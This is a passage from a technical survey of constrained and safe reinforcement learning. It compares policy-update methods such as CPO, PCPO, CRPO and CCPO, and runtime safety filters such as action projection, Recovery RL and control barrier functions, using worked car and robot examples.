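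Except in Point-Gather, the main learning curves show the shaped cost, which CPO limits, rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison, CPO nearly met the true limit without shaping, and shaping closed almost all of the remaining gap. CPO needed some tuning of its own. On the more complex robots, one standard setting for estimating cost advantages made the cost gradient look far too steep, and CPO took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose a different value by trial and error.

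### What the proved bound allows

The theoretical guarantee is a bound on how far the new policy's true cost can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound starts from the limit, not the previous policy's cost, so overshoots don't add up across updates as long as an allowed step exists.

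With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=1$, however, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}400 .$$

If an agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore allows fourteen times the cost that the worst possible policy could incur. In the experiments, which use a discount factor of 0.995, the bound is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$, while the limits range from 0.1 to 10.

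A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but slowly. Reducing it from 1,400 to 1 would require a $\delta$ two million times smaller if $\epsilon_C$ stayed the same. Normally $\epsilon_C$ would also shrink as the policies became more alike, so the actual reduction needed is less extreme. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does stay within the limit. It adds the worst-case error, about $14{,}000\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in this example, to the predicted cost. They rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

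The bound also holds only for the exact update, whereas implementations use samples, linear approximations and an estimated critic. I would therefore put very little weight on it when deciding whether to train a robot near people.

Its experimental results are better evidence than its loose bound, though most rival methods have no bound at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning methods, that the Lagrangian method they include has no theoretical guarantee of meeting its constraints.

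### Projecting the policy back to the limit

CPO's recovery step gives up on reward entirely, and the trust region limits how much cost it can remove. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two parts to avoid both problems. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, $x_{\text{free}}$, as if there were no limit. It then moves to the nearest point at which the predicted cost meets the limit:

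$$x=x_{\text{free}}-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_c^\top x_{\text{free}}+e}{g_c^\top L^{-1}g_c}\right)L^{-1}g_c .$$

The matrix $L$ defines "nearest". With $L=H$, distance is measured by how much the action probabilities change, and with $L$ set to the identity, by how much the parameters change. The two distances are the same in the two-parameter example, and the predicted changes are as follows.

| Starting cost | CPO | PCPO |
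|---|---|---|
| 0.06 below the limit | reward +0.189, cost +0.06 | reward +0.164, cost +0.06 |
| 0.3 above the limit | reward −0.12, cost −0.20 | reward −0.052, cost −0.30 |

When PCPO starts within the limit, it wastes part of its step by overshooting the limit and then returning to it. When it starts from an unsafe policy, it does better on both reward and safety and reaches the limit in one step. It can do this because the projection may take it outside the trust region. Here the step is 0.34 long, while the trust region's radius is 0.2.

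The guarantee reflects that risk. From a feasible policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. From an infeasible one, the bound replaces $\delta$ with

$$\delta+\frac{e^2}{2\,g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c},$$

which in the example raises it from 0.02 to 0.065 and makes the possible overshoot 1.8 times as large. The further a policy is from safety, the less reliable the prediction that brings it back. The proof also assumes that the policies within the limit form a convex set. Yang and colleagues concede that this may be false, and argue that a straight-line approximation is good enough for small steps.

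"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" tests PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic problems, in which the agent controls traffic lights or a group of self-driving vehicles at a bottleneck. On average, it reports 3.5 times fewer violations than the best existing methods and about 15% more reward. The gain in reward is surprising given the first row of the table, but it would make sense if CPO spent many updates in recovery. That may have been more likely in these tests because all methods used $\delta=10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the value in CPO's original experiments. The smaller value makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter but doesn't restrict PCPO's projection.

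Measuring distance by action probabilities gave steadier reward, while measuring it by parameters kept cost lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of $H$ can point the correction in the wrong direction, which would explain why leaving $H$ out of the correction helped on the larger problems.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

CPO's cost constraint has no effect on a step until the step reaches the limit. A policy can therefore head straight for the limit and then cross it because of an error in the estimated cost. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, blame this for the way CPO's cost tends to swing around the limit in practice. Their method, C-TRPO, makes policies near the limit count as further away. It replaces the KL divergence with

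$$D_C=\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\beta\Big(s\log\frac{s}{s'}-s+s'\Big),$$

where $s$ is how far the old policy's cost is below the limit, $s'$ is the same for the new policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. As $s'$ approaches zero, the term in brackets grows without bound. A trust region of any finite size therefore contains only policies inside the limit.

With this exact distance, training that starts strictly inside the limit would never violate it. But $s'$ depends on the true cost of a policy that has not been run, so the practical version of C-TRPO uses the surrogate cost, as CPO does. It also approximates the distance by a quadratic, which adds $(\beta/s)\,g_cg_c^\top$ to the matrix $H$. As $s$ shrinks, a step that changes the cost therefore counts as a larger distance.

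In the two-parameter example with $\beta=1$, the C-TRPO step is about $(0.163,\,-0.111)$, which moves the policy almost parallel to the limit. It uses 0.008 of the available 0.06 of cost and gains 0.163 of reward, while CPO uses all 0.06 and gains 0.189. C-TRPO changes only the path the policy takes during training, so training can still end at the limit if the best policy is there. Subtracting a similar barrier from the reward would also keep the policy away from the limit, but it would change which policy is best.

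Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of training stays within the limit throughout and converges to the best feasible policy. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, exact gradients, infinitely small steps, a safe starting policy and a network flexible enough to represent every policy. For steps of ordinary size, their guarantee is hardly stronger than CPO's. They prove a similar bound with a slightly smaller $\delta$, and the size of the reduction depends on the step. In the example, the extra distance takes up about 3% of the trust region, which lowers the worst-case error term by only 1.5%.

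In experiments on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading methods and accumulated notably less excess cost during training than the other high-reward methods. Part of this reduction comes from a simple recovery rule. Once a policy breaks the limit, C-TRPO keeps reducing cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, so that training doesn't resume right at the edge. When Milosevic and colleagues tested this rule separately, it helped CPO too, but C-TRPO without it still had less excess cost than CPO with it, so the new trust region also helps. Both the trust region and the recovery rule depend on the critic's cost estimates, and violations increased when the researchers added noise to those estimates on one task.

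### Asking for only part of the possible cost reduction

All of these methods allow some cost. Wagner and colleagues argue that when a cost represents a catastrophe, such as a collision with a person, the only sensible limit is zero. They show that CPO can then get stuck. For example, a robot might earn reward by entering a room, where one of its two actions is unsafe. At first it enters half the time and, once inside, sometimes takes the unsafe action. Because of the trust region, no update can reduce the probability of that action to exactly zero, so the cost is never zero and CPO stays in recovery forever. Recovery lowers cost partly by keeping the robot out of the room, and no update makes it enter more often. The robot therefore never earns more than half the reward it would get by always entering and acting safely.

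Their remedy, SB-TRPO, has no separate recovery step. Every update works out the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction of it, called the safety bias $\beta$. The rest of the update is free to pursue reward:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta,$$

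where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within the trust region. Setting $\beta=1$ gives CPO with a limit of zero. For smaller values, Wagner and colleagues prove that cost falls to the lowest achievable level and that reward rises to the best possible at that level. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an exact solution to every update. It concerns where training ends, and Wagner and colleagues explicitly leave safety during training aside, on the assumption that training takes place in a simulator.

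The working version calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to meet the requirement. With exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, the mixture lowers cost if the cost gradient isn't zero. The mixture is guaranteed not to lower reward only if the cost step alone wouldn't lower it.

The two-parameter example does not meet that condition. With $\beta=0.75$, the update has to lower cost by 0.15, and the mixture is $(-0.07,\,-0.135)$, which loses 0.07 of reward. CPO's recovery step loses more, 0.12. But solving the same problem exactly gives $(0.016,\,-0.199)$, which lowers cost by the same amount and raises reward slightly. Wagner and colleagues chose the mixture because the exact solution is numerically fragile in large networks.

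In their tests the mixture usually did better than this. On Car Circle, a driving version of the Circle task, most updates formed an angle of 60 to 70 degrees with the reward gradient and so increased reward, whereas most of CPO's updates formed an angle of 90 degrees or more. Both methods completed 99% of episodes there without any violation, but SB-TRPO earned about eight times as much reward in those episodes. The comparison with C-TRPO is less fair, because C-TRPO's guarantee requires a policy strictly inside the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. On Point Goal, a harder navigation task, SB-TRPO avoided violations in only 68% of episodes, compared with 86% for CPO, but CPO's reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding further safeguards when the policy is in use.

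## Changing the update direction when the two gradients conflict

In the two-parameter example, SB-TRPO's mixture reduced reward even though a better step existed. Several methods use the angle between the task and risk directions to search for such a step directly.

In the car example, where the policy's two parameters are speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, suppose the task direction is now $(10,\,0)$ and the risk direction is $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. They conflict, since their inner product is $-6$ and the angle between them is about 127 degrees. A step along their average, $(4.7,\,0.4)$, raises risk because its inner product with the risk direction is $-2.5$. The task direction dominates the average because it is ten times as long as the risk direction.

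A smaller weight on reward would repair this particular update. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the task direction and $1-\lambda$ the weight on the risk direction, Hao and colleagues show that both aims improve only when

$$\frac{c}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2+c}<\lambda<\frac{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|^2+c},\qquad c=-\langle g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{risk}}\rangle .$$

Here the weight must be between 5.7% and 14.3%. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the range to 0.6% to 1.6%, which doesn't overlap with the old one. The range also moves during training as the gradients change, so a weight that works for one update may fail for the next. It shrinks to nothing when the two directions are exactly opposed.

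### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) avoids choosing weights by never combining the gradients. Before each update, the method estimates the policy's costs. If every cost is below its limit plus a small tolerance, it takes an ordinary step to raise reward. Otherwise it picks one of the violated limits and takes an ordinary step to reduce that cost. The method has no multiplier to tune, and it reacts to a violation at once instead of waiting for a multiplier to adjust. Training can start from an unsafe policy, and any standard algorithm can supply the steps.

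Each CRPO step uses only the reward gradient or only the cost gradient, so it is a little surprising that the method works. In the one-decision car example, the reward gradient is 4 and the cost gradient is 0.3. One reward step therefore changes the share of fast trips about 13 times as much as one cost step, and once the car reaches its limit, each reward step takes about 13 cost steps to undo. This ratio matches the correct multiplier from the Lagrangian method, 13.3, which CRPO in effect applies through the number of cost steps it takes per reward step. The ratio also means that the policy is slightly above the threshold most of the time, although smaller steps reduce the excess.

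CRPO stores only the policies whose estimated cost was within the tolerance, and it outputs one of them at random. This mixture is better than the one in the multiplier proofs because every policy in it nearly meets the limits. A manufacturer who picks a policy once for each car therefore won't end up with some cars that always drive fast.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, both the lost reward and the excess cost of the output are, with high probability, at most proportional to

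$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ updates, where $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of state-action pairs. This is convergence to the best feasible policy, which is a strong result for such a simple rule. The rate is slow, however. With 100 state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.99$, and ignoring the constant, an error of 1 takes 100 million updates. For a two-layer neural network, the bound has a further term that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide.

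The CRPO experiments used two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with two limits each and ten runs. Costs under CRPO followed the limits almost exactly. Costs under a multiplier method with a tuned step size also ended within the limits, but they swung above and below them during training, and the method earned less reward.

Switching between reward and cost steps is inefficient because successive steps partly cancel. Suppose the car with two parameters is at its limit and every update is one unit long. A reward step gains 10 of reward and adds 0.6 of risk, while a cost step removes 1 of risk and loses 6 of reward. To keep risk constant, CRPO has to take three cost steps for every five reward steps, and those eight steps gain 32 of reward. The direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$ is at right angles to the risk direction, so eight steps along it leave risk unchanged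 and gain 64 of reward, twice as much as switching.

Changing only the length of the step doesn't achieve this. Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, keep CRPO's cost steps but use the slope and curvature of the cost to predict whether a reward step will raise it. If so, they multiply the step by

$$k=-\frac{2\,g_c^\top g_r}{g_r^\top Hg_r},$$

where $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of reward and cost and $H$ is here the matrix of second derivatives of cost. This helps when cost falls at first and rises later along the step. When the gradients conflict, cost rises from the start, and even a very short step raises it. The formula then gives either a negative $k$, which reverses the step and lowers reward, or a $k$ above 1, which the algorithm cuts back to 1, so the step stays as it was. In their one test, a navigation task, CAPO exceeded the limit less often than CPO but also earned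 less.

### Projecting both gradients

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the direction itself. When the two directions conflict, their method, PCRPO, removes from each one the part that opposes the other. With $c$ as defined above (6 in the example), the results are

$$g_{\text{task}}^+=g_{\text{task}}+\frac{c}{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{risk}},\qquad
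g_{\text{risk}}^+=g_{\text{risk}}+\frac{c}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{task}} .$$

In the example, the projected gradients are $(6.4,\,4.8)$ and $(0,\,0.8)$. For small steps, the first raises reward without changing risk, and the second reduces risk without changing reward. PCRPO follows their average, $(3.2,\,2.8)$, which has a positive inner product with both original gradients. When the gradients don't conflict, it follows the average of the original gradients.

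The best reason for the projections is that the projected average improves both aims. Gu and colleagues instead argue that, when the gradients conflict, the projected average is always at least as long as the plain average. This is true for gradients of equal length but not in general. Here the projected average has length 4.25 and the plain average has length 4.72.

PCRPO also makes CRPO's switch between objectives less abrupt by adding a slack band around the cost limit. When the cost is above the band, PCRPO only reduces cost. When it is below the band, PCRPO only raises reward, and inside the band it uses the combined update. For a simulated walking robot with a cost limit of 40, the band ran from 35 to 45. In some versions, the band narrows to zero during training.

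Gu and colleagues state that training converges to the optimum, but they prove only that each combined update raises the sum of the two objectives, given exact gradients, small enough steps and an angle below 180 degrees between the gradients. That sum is reward minus cost, which is the Lagrangian with its multiplier fixed at 1, far below the 13.3 that the one-decision car needs. Their proof also doesn't cover the switches at the edges of the band.

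In tests on the walking robot and on a humanoid that learns to stand up, PCRPO had higher reward and better safety than CRPO. On the humanoid task, a version that projected only one of the gradients did worse than the full method. However, to encourage exploration, the experimenters did not optimise safety for the first 640,000 steps, so these runs can't show whether the method keeps an agent safe while it learns.

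### Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization

Hao and colleagues use the same two projections in Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), but they weight them differently and set no cost limit. CCPO reduces the average, over starting states, of a learned risk score that ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only in the feasible set.

1. If both directions are almost zero, leave the policy unchanged. If only one is almost zero, follow the other.
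2. If the inner product is zero or positive, follow $g_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{risk}}\,g_{\text{risk}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{risk}}$ is a fixed positive weight.
3. If the inner product is negative, compute the angle $\psi$ between the directions. When $\sin\psi$ is below a small threshold, the two are almost exactly opposed and both projections almost vanish, so follow the risk direction alone.
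4. Otherwise, follow a weighted sum of the two projections.

The name comes from the last step. All sums $\alpha g_{\text{task}}^++\beta g_{\text{risk}}^+$ with weights of zero or more form a cone. Because $g_{\text{risk}}^+$ is at right angles to the task direction, the inner product of such a sum with $g_{\text{task}}$ is $\alpha\|g_{\text{task}}^+\|^2$. Likewise, its inner product with $g_{\text{risk}}$ is $\beta\|g_{\text{risk}}^+\|^2$. Every update strictly inside the cone, where both weights are positive, therefore improves both aims if the step is small enough. CCPO chooses

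$$\alpha=\frac{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|+\|g_{\text{risk}}\|},\qquad \beta=\frac{\|g_{\text{task}}\|}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|+\|g_{\text{risk}}\|},$$

so the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. In the example the weights are $1/11$ and $10/11$, and the update is

$$\tfrac1{11}(6.4,\,4.8)+\tfrac{10}{11}(0,\,0.8)\approx(0.58,\,1.16).$$

This direction makes an angle of about 63 degrees with each of the original directions, because CCPO's update always bisects the angle between them. Scaling the two originals to length 1 and adding them gives the same direction without any projections. In this example, the sum is $(0.4,\,0.8)$. The projections affect only the length of the step. For steps of length 1, the predicted changes are as follows.

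| Update | Direction | Gain in reward | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $(4.7,\,0.4)$ | 9.96 | −0.53 |
| PCRPO | $(3.2,\,2.8)$ | 7.53 | 0.08 |
| CCPO | $(0.58,\,1.16)$ | 4.47 | 0.45 |

PCRPO barely reduces risk here because the long task direction still dominates its average. CCPO gives up some reward for a much larger reduction.

The weights also allow a stronger theorem. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{risk}}$ bound how quickly each gradient can change as the parameters move. A step of size $\eta$ along $g$ then raises reward by at least

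$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{task}},g\rangle-\tfrac12L_{\text{task}}\,\eta^2\|g\|^2,$$

and the same formula with $g_{\text{risk}}$ and $L_{\text{risk}}$ bounds the reduction in risk. As the directions become more opposed, the first term shrinks in proportion to $\sin^2\psi$. With CCPO's weights, $\|g\|^2$ shrinks at least that fast, so the first term stays the larger one. Hao and colleagues conclude that a conflicting update improves both aims whenever

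$$0<\eta<\min\Big\{\frac1{2L_{\text{task}}},\ \frac1{2L_{\text{risk}}}\Big\},$$

whatever the angle and the lengths of the gradients, as long as the two are not exactly opposed. If both constants are 1 in the example, a step size of 0.4 is guaranteed to raise reward by 2.19 and reduce risk by 0.10. To guarantee any reduction in risk, PCRPO's update would need a step size below 0.035.

A further theorem shows that CCPO gets within a chosen tolerance of the *lowest achievable risk* in finitely many updates and stays there. This assumes exact gradients and a risk gradient that stays reasonably large until risk is close to its minimum. Within that region, CCPO reaches a policy from which no small step gains much reward without adding risk. Once the risk tolerance is small, halving it can multiply the first part of the bound on the number of updates by 16.

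Hao and colleagues tested CCPO on emergency braking. The policy controls how hard a car brakes as it approaches a stationary obstacle. It must avoid a collision, and it is penalised for speed and for harsh or uneven braking. The problem is small enough to compute the optimum, so they could measure how far each policy fell short of it. After 1,600 updates, CCPO avoided a collision from all 15 starting states, with a mean gap from the optimum of 1.05%. CPO also avoided collisions, but its mean gap was 39.44%. Three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, failed from at least one starting state. When CCPO was also evaluated along whole trajectories, its mean gap was 1.42% and its worst gap was 4.90%.

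These results are good, but they don't isolate the effect of the update direction, because CCPO also used its own risk score. The test didn't include PCRPO, though a comparison on four robot tasks did. The braking task also suits CCPO's objective, because many policies never hit the obstacle and the lowest achievable risk is therefore essentially zero. Once a policy reaches that level, the risk gradient nearly vanishes, and training can then improve reward without conflict.

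### What conflict means at the optimum

All of these methods treat conflict as an obstacle, but it is also a property of the solution. Consider the best policy within a limit that actually restricts reward. If the task direction had any part at right angles to the risk direction, a small step along that part would raise reward at no extra cost, and the policy wouldn't be the best. At the optimum, therefore,

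$$g_{\text{task}}=-\lambda^*g_{\text{risk}},\qquad \lambda^*\ge 0,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the right price. The two directions are exactly opposed. The angle of 127 degrees in the example shows that there is still something to gain, and a successful method would make the conflict worse until it reached 180 degrees.

But an angle of 180 degrees doesn't prove that training has finished. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that two policies can have similar gradients but be at very different distances from the limit. The one-decision car is the extreme case because its gradients are exactly opposed for every policy. The table shows what each method does at three policies. The limit is 0.2, PCRPO's band runs from 0.17 to 0.23, and average cost replaces CCPO's risk score.

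| Fast trips | Cost | Best change | CRPO | PCRPO | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | speed up | speeds up | speeds up | slows down |
| 33% | 0.20 | none | speeds up slightly, then returns | stops | slows down |
| 90% | 0.37 | slow down | slows down | slows down | slows down |

CRPO stays near the optimum but never settles. PCRPO stalls anywhere in the band around the cost limit, because both projections are zero when the gradients are exactly opposed. A car that starts slow stops improving when its cost enters the band at about 0.17, with a reward of 6.93 instead of 7.33. A car that starts fast stops at a cost of about 0.23, which is over the limit. Narrowing the band to zero removes this problem, and in the walking-robot tests the versions with a narrowing band ended at the cost limit.

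CCPO uses its fallback on every update and ends with a car that always drives slowly, with a reward of 6. With more parameters, it would first make all the improvements that help both aims. Once the two gradients were almost opposed, it would start to give up reward for lower risk, even if the policy was already well within any limit an engineer had in mind. This follows from the theorem, which guarantees near-minimal risk. The behaviour is right when the requirement is to avoid collisions altogether, as in the braking test, but not when the limit allows some risk.

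One possible fix is to check for conflict only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does this when choosing which actions an agent should explore. The constraint is inactive while the predicted cost is within the limit. Above the limit, the method looks for a change of action that both increases reward and reduces cost, which exists unless the two gradients lie along the same line.

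### Using the distance to the limit

Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, let the distance to the limit set the weight of each gradient. If $\bar c$ is the average cost of recent episodes, the weight on the cost gradient is

$$w_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\bar c-md)}},$$

and the reward gradient gets the rest. Here $m$ is a fraction below 1, so the weight reaches one half somewhat before the limit $d$, and $k$ sets how sharply it rises. With a limit of 25, $m=0.8$ and $k=1$, the weight on cost is below 1% at a cost of 15, 50% at 20 and above 99% at 25.

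When the gradients conflict, KFCPO projects only the cost gradient, so part of the conflict remains. In the two-parameter example, the update still raises risk unless $w_c$ is above 90%, which it reaches at a cost of about 22.2. Lim and Yoo acknowledge the remaining conflict but argue that it does little harm because it is large only when the policy is well within the limit. This argument fails when the gradients are exactly opposed. The projected cost gradient is then zero, so the update can only raise reward, whatever weight the cost gradient has. In the one-decision example, KFCPO would speed the car up even at a cost of 0.37. Exact opposition is unlikely in a large network, but the gradients come close to it near the optimum.

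Lim and Yoo ran KFCPO on four navigation tasks, three times each, and it kept average cost within the limit on all four. On two tasks where the robot had to press buttons, no other method stayed within the limit, though all methods had low rewards there. On PointGoal, KFCPO's reward was 50% higher than that of the best rival that stayed within the limit. CPO's reward was higher still, but its average cost was 28.05, which exceeded the limit, compared with 21.46 for KFCPO. The weights may not explain all of these results, because KFCPO also approximates the Fisher information matrix layer by layer, where CPO uses conjugate gradients, and it undoes any update that changes the policy too much.

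Fan and colleagues instead use the distance to move the policy towards the limit from either side. Their update has one part at right angles to the cost gradient, which raises reward, and another along the cost gradient, which moves the cost towards the limit. If the cost is below the limit, the update raises it. When the gap is small, closing it increases reward by the gap times $\langle g_r,g_c\rangle/\|g_c\|^2$. For the car that stalled at 0.17, this is $0.03\times 13.3=0.4$, the reward it was missing. They prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the cost converges to the limit, and that if the policy also converges, its reward and cost gradients lie along one line.

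The method assumes that the limit restricts reward. If the best policy overall already meets the limit, the method still pushes the safety cost up to it, which adds danger without increasing reward. This makes it a poor choice for an engineer who sets a generous limit as a precaution. In its only benchmark test, a navigation task, the method stayed closest to the limit and earned the highest reward, while CRPO's cost settled well below the limit. This conflicts with the results of Xu and colleagues, in which CRPO followed its limits almost exactly. Each result comes from one or two tasks, so it is hard to say which is typical.

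### When the gradients are only estimates

Nearly all of the theorems about update directions assume exact gradients, but training uses estimates from a batch of episodes. Because CCPO's update bisects the angle $\psi$, it is certain to reduce risk only if the estimated risk direction is off by less than $90-\psi/2$ degrees. In the example, this margin is 27 degrees for CCPO and only about 4 for PCRPO. When $\psi$ is 170 degrees, CCPO's margin falls to 5 degrees, and it keeps shrinking as the policy approaches an optimum on the limit. The guarantee of joint improvement is therefore least reliable late in training, when the policy is close to the one that people will use.

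The projections and weights depend on the same noisy gradients that they combine, so random errors bias the update instead of averaging out. Gu and colleagues note that this bias can prevent such methods from converging to an optimum. They suggest training the critic for longer before each update to make its estimates more accurate. Hao and colleagues assume that the errors vanish. Accurate critics are especially hard to train when violations are rare, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse costs and noisy gradients partly explain why every method they tested, including their own, still had violations on the harder navigation tasks.

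## Correcting unsafe actions while the policy runs

The methods described so far change the policy during training but do not check its actions while it runs. A safety filter is a program that checks every action the policy proposes and changes the unsafe ones before they reach the machine.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue on statistical grounds that training alone can't make a car safe enough. Suppose that at most one trip in a billion may end in an accident, and that an ordinary trip has a reward between −1 and 1. The penalty for an accident must then be well above a billion, or reckless driving will have the higher average reward. With a penalty of 10 billion, the variance of the reward is about $10^{-9}\times(10^{10})^2=10^{11}$, so estimating the average reward to within 1 takes about 100 billion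 trips. Replacing the penalty with a limit on accident probability doesn't help much, because the car still has only one accident to learn from per billion trips, on average.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the safety rules out of the learning. A learned policy sets only the aims: a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for every other vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A planner that doesn't learn then looks for the trajectory that best fits these aims, among those that stay on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. They showed the system handling a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some have to cross over. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and don't compare the system with any other. The planned trajectories lasted only one second. At the paper's speed of 16 metres per second,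 a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop, so a trajectory could satisfy both rules and still end where a crash is unavoidable.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, apply it to measurable quantities such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Before training starts, the agent takes random actions, and a network $w(s)$ learns how strongly each part of an action changes the measured quantity $z$ in one step. The filter then solves

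$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z(s)+w(s)^\top a\le z_{\max},$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action. If at most one limit is active at a time and a safe action exists, the solution is

$$a=a_{\text{prop}}-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{z(s)+w(s)^\top a_{\text{prop}}-z_{\max}}{\|w(s)\|^2}\right)w(s).$$

For example, a car's action might consist of acceleration and steering to the left, with $z$ measuring its closeness to an obstacle on the right. With $z=0.8$, a maximum of 1 and $w=(0.3,\,-0.4)$, the proposed action $(2,\,0)$ would bring $z$ to 1.4. The filter changes the action to $(1.52,\,0.64)$, so the car accelerates a little less and steers away, which brings $z$ to exactly 1. This is the smallest correction, but it doesn't necessarily lose the least reward, because the calculation doesn't include reward.

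Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on two tasks that control a ball's velocity and two that control a spaceship's thrust. In ten runs of each task, the agent never violated a limit with the filter in place, whereas an agent penalised for getting close to the walls committed many violations at every setting they tried. In the spaceship tasks, where touching a wall ended the episode, only the agent with the filter learned to reach the target.

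These tasks suit a filter that looks one step ahead. A spaceship can't stop at once, so the researchers made the filter start correcting its actions a short distance from each wall. A heavier or faster machine would need a larger margin. The researchers also found that a more accurate model didn't always make a safer filter. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network could fit the data better, but the resulting filter protected the agent less well.

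The closest safe action isn't always the best substitute for an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared three methods: projection, which substitutes the closest safe action; masking, which lets the policy choose only among safe actions; and replacement, which substitutes a random safe action or one from a backup controller. All three kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe. Replacement had the highest average reward across five learning algorithms, even though its substitutes may be unrelated to the actions the policy proposed.

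### Handing control to a recovery policy

A projection requires a description of the safe actions. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead learns from examples of failure, so it can be used with camera images. It uses a task policy trained only to increase reward and a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk.

1. People or simple programs collect examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.
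2. A risk critic learns from these examples to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that make this estimate small.
3. At each step in use, the task policy proposes an action. If its estimated risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot executes it. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. Both policies and the critic keep learning from the results.

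Discounting can make the takeover come too late. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and needs 25 metres to stop. Once it is slightly closer than that, it will crash even under full braking, about 2.5 seconds later, or 25 steps at ten steps per second. With a risk discount of 0.8 per step, the critic's risk estimate is only $0.8^{25}\approx0.004$, so a takeover threshold of 0.2 would let the car drive past the last point at which it could stop. The discount would have to be above 0.938 to prevent this.

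Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of task successes to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method on six simulated tasks, and three times on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. They tuned the discount and the threshold for these tasks. On most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so detecting danger was often easier than escaping it. When the task was to lift one block without toppling others, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the robot's movements did much better than one without a model.

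### Which action a critic should learn from

When a filter changes the policy's action, the risk critic has to learn from the executed action, but it is easy to train it on the proposed one by mistake. Suppose the car's policy proposes accelerating towards the lorry, the filter brakes instead, and nothing happens. If the risk critic is trained on this outcome as the result of accelerating, it learns that accelerating there is safe. Its risk estimate drops below the threshold, the filter stops intervening, and the car crashes. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Comprehensive Guide to Modern Deep RL and Intelligent Systems* (2026) extends this rule to critics in general, since otherwise a critic attributes results to actions that didn't produce them.

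Recovery RL follows the rule for its risk critic, which learns from the executed action, but not for its task policy, which learns from the *proposed* action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task, because the policy received no feedback on its own proposals and could keep making the same unsafe ones. The exception makes sense if the filter is treated as part of the environment, since proposing to accelerate then leads to braking. But the resulting values hold only while that filter is in place, and they don't measure how safe the proposal would be without it.

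### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows $h$ to fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. For a machine whose state changes at the rate $F(x)+G(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(F(x)+G(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of $h$. If the condition always holds and $h$ starts at zero or above, $h$ can never become negative. Because $u$ enters linearly, finding the smallest correction is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly:

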